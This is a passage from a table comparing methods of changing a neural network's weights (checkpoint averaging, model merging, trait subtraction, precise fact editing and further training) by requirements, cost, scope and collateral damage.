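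| Average | Late checkpoints from one run | Minutes | Noise in the weights | Little, unless the checkpoints are too far apart |
| Merge | Specialists with a shared base | Minutes, plus any specialist training | Whole skills | Part of each skill, especially after long fine-tuning |
| Subtract | Examples of the trait, and tests to set the strength | A short fine-tuning run and repeated testing | A broad trait or ability | Related abilities |
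| Precise edit | A theory of where facts are stored, and a method that suits the architecture | About 10 seconds per fact | One fact, in one direction | Facts about similar subjects; after thousands of edits, earlier edits and general ability |
| Further training | Examples or teacher models | Under a second per fact; days for a set of skills | Anything that examples or teachers can demonstrate | Skills that the new data leaves out |
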